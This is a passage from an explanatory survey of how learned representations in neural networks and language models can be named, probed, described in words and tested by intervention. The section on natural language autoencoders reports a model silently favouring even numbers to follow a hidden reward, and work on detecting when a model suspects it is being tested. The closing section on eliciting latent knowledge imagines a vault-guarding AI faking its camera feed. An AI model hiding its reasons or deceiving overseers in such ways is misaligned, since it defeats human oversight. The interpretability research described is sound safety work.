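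In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one text model into those of another without paired examples. The translated vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the second model's own, with a similarity of up to about 0.92 out of 1. Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with a language model's descriptions of the same places. After they fitted the two sets of vectors to each other, the typical similarity was about 0.60. Images and descriptions together explained 77% of the variation in the wealth measure, compared with 63% for images alone.

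Other results are much weaker. He and colleagues compared two language models' word vectors with electrical activity in the brains of people listening to stories, and the better model's average correlation was only about 0.09. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that some of the agreement may come from the methods. Many models share similar training objectives, which tend to arrange vectors in similar ways, and some popular measures indicate a match even when the overall shapes of the two spaces differ. The data also share a human point of view, since ordinary cameras record only the light people can see.

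### One structure, many domains

Even perfect agreement wouldn't settle what the vectors are about. The similarities for dog, wolf and lorry would fit three villages just as well, two of them close together and the third far away. Philosophers have made this objection since at least 1928, when Max Newman raised it. The 2023 version of the paper concludes that structural matches are too easy to find to make something a representation by themselves. As with the codes that fitted the same training signal equally well, something else has to determine which candidate is right.

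A set of thousands of words is less likely than a small set to share its pattern of similarities with some other collection of things by chance. But the researchers in these experiments had already chosen which two collections to compare. Schnaus and colleagues' program found the best way to match ten words with pictures of the same ten categories. It didn't have to determine that the words were about those categories rather than something else.

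The philosopher Anders Søgaard proposed that a system that learned to map word vectors onto image vectors would connect words to what they stand for. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) disputes that this would amount to reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding also applies here, since an image vector is another representation.

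Huh and colleagues made a more ambitious claim in 2024, in their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that as models grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their reasoning uses a measure of how often two events occur together:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 10%, and both together in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1%, so they appear together five times as often as expected, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. If photographs and sentences both record every scene completely and without ambiguity, this value is the same in the photographs as in the sentences. Certain training methods make the products of vectors approximate these values, so with enough data an image model and a text model should end up with the same geometry.

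The assumption about recording is far from true. Much writing records no scene, and a photograph leaves out what is behind the camera. Ramidi and Scharp also point out that "dragon" has nearly the same position among English words as its counterpart has among Portuguese ones, close to words for serpents and monsters, and that pictures of dragons fit the same pattern. Dragons don't exist, so models can share a structure even when it has nothing to refer to.

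Ramidi and Scharp explain the shared structure by its cause. People experience dogs and leads together, so they write about them together and photograph them together, and both text and photographs preserve the pattern. They suggest that a language model's words need only the right patterns, caused in the right way, to have meaning. This is better than structure alone, because the cause rules out the villages. But it doesn't explain misrepresentation. A text that repeats a false claim also has patterns with a cause, and the account needs a way to count the claim as false of the world rather than true of people's beliefs.

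They also use shared structure to help the octopus. Given a camera, it could compute vectors for its own pictures and search for a mapping between these and the vectors for the islanders' words, to learn which words go with which things. It could then produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. This would be a real advance, but only if the octopus already knew what its picture vectors were about. Shared structure can transfer reference from one set of vectors to another, but something else has to supply it first.

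Rhee thinks the whole debate relies too much on the image of a word hooking onto a thing. A person shows that they mean Paris in France by answering questions, accepting corrections and distinguishing it from Paris in Texas, and no single link between word and city accounts for all of this. On Rhee's view, a language model has at most a derivative kind of reference, spread over many numerical relations that training has extracted from human language. This account fits how such models work better than one that gives each thing its own vector. But it mainly describes the pattern that reference leaves in language, and it still depends on the history of human use to connect that pattern to Paris.

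If some learned states refer, people may have no words for what they refer to. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training might lead a model to track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond to human concepts. Bonet and Geffner's program had already produced a small example, Ntable-OR-Non, its odd predicate for stacks of blocks.

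## Naming what a network has learned

Bonet and Geffner could name Ntable-OR-Non because their program also produced the rules that used it, and the rules were short enough to read. Most learned states come without such rules. A learned state is *legible* if people can work out what it stands for and put it into words. Legibility is separate from grounding, because a state can track something in the world that people have no word for. A state can also have a clear name but track something other than what the name describes.

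A planner can use Latplan's bits, but people can't read them. Asai and colleagues explain that training determines each bit's meaning, which need not match any human notion. Latplan's pictures of its plans show people what each whole state is, but not what the individual bits mean. Someone who wanted to name z36 could flip it and compare the pictures before and after. But many strings of bits don't correspond to any arrangement of the tiles, so the second picture might show nothing recognisable.

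### Units with names chosen in advance

In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people choose named concepts before training, such as "bone spurs" for X-rays of knees, and label examples of each. The network learns to predict each concept from the image with a separate unit, and the labelled examples tie that unit to the concept's name. A final layer predicts the diagnosis from those units alone. A doctor can read the units, correct one that is wrong, and see how the diagnosis changes.

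A unit named after a concept can carry information that its name doesn't mention, because it usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose the "bone spurs" unit outputs 0.95 when the joint is also badly worn and 0.85 when it isn't. Both numbers mean that there are bone spurs, but the final layer can use the difference to estimate the wear. Researchers call this *leakage*. If the concepts and the diagnosis are learned together, training can increase leakage, because the extra information improves the diagnosis. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the obvious remedies don't fully work. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, but it wouldn't guarantee that a 1 always meant bone spurs.

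The name is even less reliable when nobody labels the concepts. In the self-driving car that gets its decisions right through a reasoning shortcut, the "red light" unit may respond to pedestrians too, so the car's explanation for stopping could cite a red light that wasn't there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be no use either, since it would rely on a unit that is only named "pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues point out that people tend to trust such names because in ordinary logic programming the programmer makes each name match its meaning.

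### Linear probes

Language models have no units with names chosen in advance. They process text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer every word or piece of a word has its own long list of numbers, called an *activation*. A *linear probe* tests whether activations contain information about a property that a researcher has chosen:

1. The researcher picks a property, such as "this sentence is in French", and collects sentences with and without it.
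2. The model processes the sentences, and the researcher records an activation h for each.
3. A fitting program finds weights w and a constant b that bring p = sigmoid(w · h + b) close to 1 for the French sentences and close to 0 for the others.
4. The researcher tests the formula on sentences that played no part in the fitting.

For a two-number activation h = (2, 1), with w = (1.5, −1) and b = 0, the sum is 2 and the probe gives an 88% probability that the sentence is French.

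A linear probe is trained on labelled examples to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in French, from a network's activations. The researcher names the property, and a correlation across the examples ties that name to the activations. The probe only computes a weighted sum, so it has little ability to work out the answer itself. If it succeeds, the activations probably contain the information in an accessible form, but the model may never use it. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the property, such as talk of food if all the French sentences came from recipes. A probe can also find only properties that someone thought to look for.

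### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of properties. The reason for using one is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has numbers in an activation, so the features overlap and a single number takes part in many of them. The autoencoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and then rebuilds the activation:

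z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping few entries active, either with a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number. Latplan's later prior also favoured codes with most entries off. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation.

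Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training requires the features to be readable. The names come afterwards, usually from a language model that reads the passages in which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and the score measures how often it is right. So the name consists of words a language model learned from human text, and is tied to the feature by its success at predicting when the feature is active.

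*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this procedure to neurons in a network designed so that few are active at once. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and used it to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron (half did). The average score was 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary network that predicted text equally well scored only 0.605, so sparsity made it much easier to find a name that worked.

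These scores can overstate how well a label fits. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early demonstration of the method, reports considerably lower scores when the test used only randomly chosen passages than when it also included those with the strongest responses. The features still scored better than the alternatives. But a description based on a feature's strongest responses may not fit its weaker ones. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can also score well by describing something that merely tends to occur when the feature is active.

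### Good labels on untrained networks

If a good label shows that a network has learned a concept, a network that has learned nothing shouldn't produce features with good labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder.

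In the largest model, the label scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. The overlap was smaller in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer networks had found that the scores separated trained from random quite well. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual vector in the trained model with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the method doesn't give high scores to just anything.

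A random network can have well-labelled features because it still gives each word the same vector every time, and random weights can preserve much of the structure in their input. Heap and colleagues showed this with small artificial examples, although they left open how much of their result this explains. A feature in such a network might respond only to the word "lion". The label "the word lion" would be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about lions. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the feature wouldn't refer to lions either, because nothing had selected it for that function.

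The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they remained tied to one word or a few. The experiment shows that a high average score isn't evidence that training produced the features, though it doesn't show that labels for trained networks are wrong. Researchers should run the same procedure on a random network for comparison.

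### Features that another run doesn't find

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then matched the features of the two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

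The runs shared 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, and only 30% of about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good labels. One, whose label scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its closest match in the other run was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

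In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found better agreement between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the activations of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The smaller number of features may partly explain the better agreement, since Paulo and Belrose had found that larger autoencoders agree less.

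Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the effect of removing features. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more harm, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. Many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable features.

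The unstable features weren't just noise, because together those from one run covered nearly the same region of the activations as those from another. Each run divided that region differently. Position and brightness posed the same problem, since two mixtures of them fitted the images as well as the originals. In such a region, a label can accurately describe a feature that exists only because of one training run's starting point. A name is much better justified if the feature recurs in nearly every run and the model's predictions get worse without it.

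### Descriptions in whole sentences

Some newer methods have one language model describe another's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training tasks include answering questions with known answers, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the text around an activation. As with a probe, the person asking chooses which property to ask about, but they don't have to collect labelled examples of it. The oracle supplies the words of the answer, and its training on other questions links them to the activation.

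A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools "don't speak for themselves", as the company put it in its announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The new method replaces the autoencoder's code with English text:

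1. A *verbalizer*, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description.
2. A *reconstructor*, built from the early layers of the same model, receives only the description and produces an activation.
3. Training adjusts both to make this activation closer to the original.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

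FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A system that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared error were 3 and the average squared distance from the mean were 10, the score would be 0.7.

The two models could develop a private code, because this objective doesn't require the description to be readable or even to be about the activation. To keep the text in English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This alone produced a reconstruction score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original writing style. The wording comes from Claude's summaries and the human text behind them, while the reconstruction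 score ties it to the activation.

The tests showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A language model that describes another model's activations also has knowledge of its own. If the target model has just processed a sentence about the United States and the describer answers that the country's currency is the dollar, the answer could come from the target's activations or from the describer's own knowledge.

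*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two earlier methods have this problem. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training, while LIT first trains the describer to answer questions about activations. As a control, the same kind of model received the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

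| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

On these questions, access to the activations gave no overall advantage. The describer might have been recovering the text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that this was possible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the same problem, text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

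Li and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which the describers had not been trained on. Both methods got every question wrong. When the describer was given the same kind of training, it began to get some right. In another version, the researchers trained only the describer on the biographies. A faithful describer should have scored zero, but LIT answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those had to come from the describer because the target had never been trained on the invented facts.

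These results are strong evidence against trusting a description just because it is correct, but they cover small models and methods older than natural language autoencoders. One way to check a newer method is to keep the possible answers fixed and replace the activation with one from a different text, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does. If the readout uses the activation, the ranking of the answers should change.

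An activation oracle, a model that describes a network's activations in words, can leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

The best evidence that descriptions can add something comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. The model received either the text or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried.

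This is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. The activations seem to contain information that is missing from Qwen3-8B's answers to direct questions. Alternatively, the verbalizer, a copy of the same model with extra training, may have become better at inferring that information from whatever text it could recover. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The advantage also depends on Qwen3-8B's weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the text.

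### What reconstruction leaves open

A description can mislead its reader even when it is good enough to rebuild the activation. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading a description of a mouse will think it describes a rabbit. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score can determine what the words mean. The car's swap of pedestrians and red lights went uncorrected in the same way.

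Denamganaï also tested what readers learn from the descriptions, using about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a generator wrote a true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. A score of 0% means the evidence helped no more than shuffled evidence, and 100% means it allowed a perfect ranking. For Qwen, the descriptions or activations identified which conversation an account came from fairly well, scoring 58% to 74%. But when a language model used the descriptions to pick the true account from the false ones, it scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the conversation itself.

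Most of the details that distinguish a true account from a nearly true one are missing from the descriptions or wrong. A private code between Qwen's verbalizer and its reconstructor wasn't the main reason, since a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer did no worse with its descriptions than the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Claude. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might get the subject right but name a source the text never mentions. The researchers recommend looking for themes and giving more weight to a detail that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

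More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. In the Claude models, their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which scores a description by the whole range of activations it is compatible with instead of by a single reconstruction. This limited the growth in unsupported details while keeping the gain in usefulness.

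Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy. For the last 50 steps of training, they used a language model to reward claims it could verify from the text and penalise false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer training made the descriptions less informative about a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Their explanation is that words that help rebuild the activation can take the place of words that would help a person.

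Rewarding truth in this way works only for claims that someone can check against the text. The more interesting claims are about what the model is doing. Denamganaï tested one of these, whether a hint in a multiple-choice prompt had caused the model's answer, by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little from them about its effect. Bazzani and Mossing, who got flat results on a similar test, suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result counts against that as a general explanation, though it came from different models.

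Šekrst and Geld give an example of the underlying problem. A state might be described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, the part about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score. That part would look like an explanation, but training would not have tested it.

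### Changing the state to test the name

All these names come from outside the network. People choose the concepts for bottleneck models and probes, and language models trained on human text write the labels and descriptions. Deleting every label would not change the network's answers. The names are therefore extrinsic in Harnad's sense, like the word "horse" in the riding school's database.

The usual reply is that people choose the name of an internal state but not whether it fits, because the name implies a prediction about what will happen if someone changes that state. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered "Austin", and a feature labelled "Texas" was active along the way. When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model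 answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had merely accompanied the question, there would have been no reason to expect the swap to produce that answer.

A weakness of the Dallas experiment is that its features came from a substitute network, trained to imitate the original but easier to inspect. Šekrst and Geld still accept the test as the best available because the changed answer came from the original network, so a label based on a bad imitation would probably have failed the test.

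Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to make similar interventions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting activations, Δ, gave them a direction in which to push the real one:

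h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The push worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". This is good evidence that the state at the line break influences the rhyme, but the push might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

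Their next experiment is less open to that objection. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and applied the resulting change at a single point in the instructions. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change had a weaker effect. The word "penalty" doesn't name an odd number, so the edit must have affected something the model used to choose its answer.

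The descriptions also led researchers to a discovery they could confirm outside the network. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the Russian replies. This suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and that faulty training examples might be the cause. The researchers then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

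Successful interventions partly answer the objection that the names are extrinsic. People supply the name "Texas" and could replace it with z36, but the network's internal state would play the same role in leading from Dallas to Austin if nobody had named it. Likewise, a Latplan bit with no name can have a definite role in every plan that uses it. The intervention on the network shows that "Texas" correctly describes the internal state's role. It doesn't settle whether that state refers to Texas, which may also depend on how the network acquired it.

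The result of an intervention can also be consistent with more than one name for an internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the intervention would have had the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not that "belief" is the right word for it.

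This uncertainty matters most for states that researchers can't check any other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested, even if it never says so in its answers. The descriptions suggested suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged only two, both about designing tests. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers would need artificial-looking prompts that the model has good reason to think are real, and realistic ones that it has good reason to think are tests.

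## How far a learned symbol can be relied on

A name can fit a learned state in every case anyone has checked and still be wrong in the next one. Whether this does harm depends on what people use the state for. Latplan's bits don't need to be very reliable if a plan only has to work, since someone can look at the pictures before moving a tile. A learned symbol has to be much more reliable when people base a proof on it or use it to find out about things they can't check themselves.

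### What a planner's proof covers

Some search methods provably find the shortest plan, but only in the model the planner receives. Let L be the length of the shortest plan in the learned model, and L* the length of the shortest solution to the real puzzle. L can't be greater than L* if the model contains every real move, and it can't be smaller if the model contains only real moves. The guarantee extends to the real puzzle only if both conditions hold, and the planner can't check either.

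Asai and colleagues compared Latplan's plans with the shortest solutions to the actual puzzles, using a search method that guarantees the shortest plan in the learned model. For Lights Out, the mandrill puzzle and Sokoban, 150 of the 151 valid plans were also the shortest solutions to the actual puzzles. For the puzzle with handwritten digits, only 17 of 72 were, although the same guarantee held in the learned model.

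A valid plan that is longer than necessary suggests that the model lacks a move the puzzle allows, perhaps because Latplan learned an unnecessary precondition that rules it out. Unstable bits can also lengthen a plan, because the planner may take extra actions to match spare bits in the goal's code.

Extra moves are worse, because a plan that uses them can be impossible to carry out. In *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, Takata and Fukunaga (2023) found that the state with the most moves in each search of the learned digit puzzle had about 125 on average, while no state in the real puzzle has more than four. One of the plans they print includes a picture with two zeros and a smudge that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6.

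Latplan was trained with 60 combinations of settings, and each resulting model was tested on 20 problems from a puzzle. Three combinations led to a shortest solution every time. Another produced a plan for all 20 problems, but none of the plans was valid. Only a checking program with the puzzle's rules written into it could tell the good models from the bad one, and anyone who knows the rules well enough to write such a program could probably use a better learning method than Latplan.

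Takata and Fukunaga's own remedy needs less knowledge. Their planner turns each state back into a picture during the search and gives priority to states whose pictures have roughly the same overall mix of pixels as the goal. Sliding a tile moves pixels around without adding or removing a tile, so a picture with two zeros should have a different mix from the goal. The method produced many more valid plans for tile puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi. It wouldn't suit Lights Out, where every move changes how much of the picture is white. The planner also can no longer prove that its plans are optimal, because it puts realistic states ahead of short plans.

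### A proof about pedestrians

The same gap appears when engineers try to prove that a system is safe. Suppose they want to show that a car always stops for pedestrians. They can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so they use a trained detector, often supplied by someone else. A program translates the detector and the driving system into logical formulas, then searches for an image in which the detector detects a pedestrian but the car doesn't stop.

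If no such image exists, the engineers have proved that

c(x) = 1 implies "stop", for every image x,

where c(x) is the detector's output. They wanted to prove that g(x) = 1 implies "stop", where g(x) is 1 when there really is a pedestrian. To get from one to the other they also need g(x) = 1 to imply c(x) = 1. Nobody can prove that without a formal definition of g, so they have to estimate it by testing the detector on labelled photographs. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the proof doesn't cover that pedestrian.

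The self-driving car that swaps its concepts of pedestrians and red lights passes the check that it stops for pedestrians. The conclusion is true, but the car stops for pedestrians because it classifies them as red lights. The engineers have actually proved that it stops for red lights.

### The same concepts under new rules

The car's swapped concepts do no harm until someone reuses them. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, engineers put the same concept extractor into an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The swap is now dangerous, even though the rules are correct and the network hasn't changed.

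| What is in the road | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Right action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |

A driving system that must stop for pedestrians and red lights can follow that rule perfectly even if it has swapped the two concepts. In an ambulance that may run red lights but must still stop for pedestrians, the same system waits at a red light when the crossing is empty and drives on when someone is in the road and there is no red light. The swap is one of 27 ways to map true concepts to learned ones that fit the ordinary rule. Only 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of these maps are also right in every emergency, because they must map each of the two scenes with a pedestrian to either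 of those scenes, and a red light alone to itself. Fifteen of the 27 would send the ambulance on in at least one scene with a pedestrian. These counts aren't probabilities, because training may favour some maps over others, but they show that fitting the ordinary rule does little to guarantee correct behaviour under the emergency rule.

In the earlier notation, a map α that satisfies β(α(g)) = β(g) for the old rules must also satisfy it for the new ones. Only the intended map works under every possible rule, because if α changes any combination of concepts, some rule will treat the original and the replacement differently, and the system will fail under that rule.

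New training can also build on an old mistake. Marconato and colleagues imagine teaching the car that it must stop at stop signs. Because the network already swaps pedestrians and red lights, it may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing. Checking the network against a few labelled photographs of pedestrians at crossings without a red light would be an easy precaution before either change, because it would reveal the swap directly.

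### Tracking a feature across contexts

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes treating grounding as a matter of degree and using observation to assess it. In his view, a symbol is grounded to the extent that its value tracks some feature of the world, and the useful question is which feature it tracks and in which contexts.

His strict version compares a system's symbol f with a feature w that an observer already understands. The symbol is perfectly grounded, for that observer, if

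P(f = n | h) = P(w = n | h)

for every value n and every history h of what the observer has seen. In words, whatever the observer learns, the best guess about the symbol is also the best guess about the feature.

Hardly any learned symbol is reliable in every situation. Suppose two people each keep a count of how many people are in a room, and take turns going in. Each count is reliable while its keeper is inside and much less so afterwards. Even the person inside could mistake a lifelike robot for a person in poor light. An observer who knows when each count is reliable can still make good use of both.

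By this criterion, the "pedestrian" unit in the swapped car is very well grounded, because it tracks red lights in every scene the car meets. Its name is wrong, but an observer who found out what it tracked could rename it and use it safely in the ambulance. A unit that responded to pedestrians by day and parked bicycles at night would be a harder problem, since no single name would fit. Latplan's bits are grounded in this sense as long as the digits keep their position and style, but not when someone rotates the digits.

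A system can meet the criterion without having the feature as a concept of its own. Armstrong imagines someone who feels fear and disgust together only when cold. An observer can infer the temperature from that combination, although the person has no single symbol for it. So meeting the criterion doesn't establish whether a state *refers* to anything in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, which depends on the state's function and history. Two clocks that keep the same time would also meet the criterion. Someone who only wants to know the time can accept that, provided they know when the clocks might drift apart.

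An observer who is free to choose any interpretation could read a meaning into anything, given a long enough key. Armstrong compares an encyclopaedia in an undeciphered script with a random text of the same length. A short bilingual text would be enough to decipher the encyclopaedia, because its author wrote about the same world that its readers live in. A key to the random text would have to contain all the information itself. Likewise, if the only way to say what z36 stands for is to list its value in all 362,880 arrangements of the puzzle, the meaning comes from the list and not from z36.

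### Testing invented words

*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) turned a similar idea into a set of tests. A program learned nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", as names for kinds of picture. An unchanged copy of DINOv2, the vision network that had improved latent action models, turned each picture into a vector. In the simplest version, the program averaged the vectors of each word's examples and gave a new picture the word whose average was closest to the picture's vector.

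Vera counts a word as grounded if it passes four kinds of test:

- **Naming.** With five examples each of frogs, horses and ships, the program named 59 of 60 new pictures correctly. With ten examples it named them all.
- **Retrieval.** Given a word, the program has to pick a matching picture. When the pool of ten included lookalikes, it succeeded only 46.5% of the time for words that named a single category, although it was right about 94% of the time when naming such pictures.
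- **Rejection.** The program should refuse to name things for which it has no word. At the best setting it accepted no unknown pictures, but it also rejected 30% of those it should have recognised.
- **Falsification controls.** The ability should disappear when the experimenter breaks the link between words and pictures. With random vectors in place of DINOv2's, naming fell to 30%, about what guessing would give.

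In one control, Vera consistently mismatched the pictures and their vectors, and accuracy fell to zero. The program had systematically swapped the three words, so each still tracked one kind of picture, but the wrong kind. A score far below chance is therefore a sign that words are connected to the wrong kinds of picture, rather than unconnected.

Naming also depended heavily on what DINOv2 had already learned. Accuracy was about 85% when a word covered two categories that DINOv2 represents similarly. It fell to 53% when the two were represented very differently, where guessing would score 33%. A further experiment separated similarity of appearance from similarity of meaning, and only appearance predicted how well the program learned a word. A system may therefore struggle to learn a word like "dangerous" from a handful of pictures, since dangerous things don't look alike.

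Agreement between programs was weak evidence of grounding. The programs learned from different examples and never communicated, yet when enough of them agreed on a new picture, their shared answer was right 98.3% of the time. They could do this because they all used DINOv2, so any mistake in DINOv2 would also have affected them all.

The tests are more demanding than a single accuracy score, and their controls in particular are worth copying. Vera acknowledges that the program doesn't learn to see, has no body, and learns no grammar, so by Harnad's definition its words aren't yet symbols. The tests also leave out much of what Armstrong's criterion requires. They check whether the program rejects new kinds of thing, but not whether "slithy" still picks out frogs in drawings or in the dark. And the experimenter always knows the right answer, which won't be true for every system that people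 want to rely on.

### When people can't check the answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem of systems that represent things their users can't check. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and controls many locks, sensors and machines.

The AI contains a *predictor*, which takes the camera's recent video and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Most such actions protect the diamond. But some might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

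To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that the camera will be showing a picture. Engineers could try the obvious plan of adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple situations where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

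Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Here, s is the predictor's internal state and v is everything a person can observe, namely the video and the list of actions.

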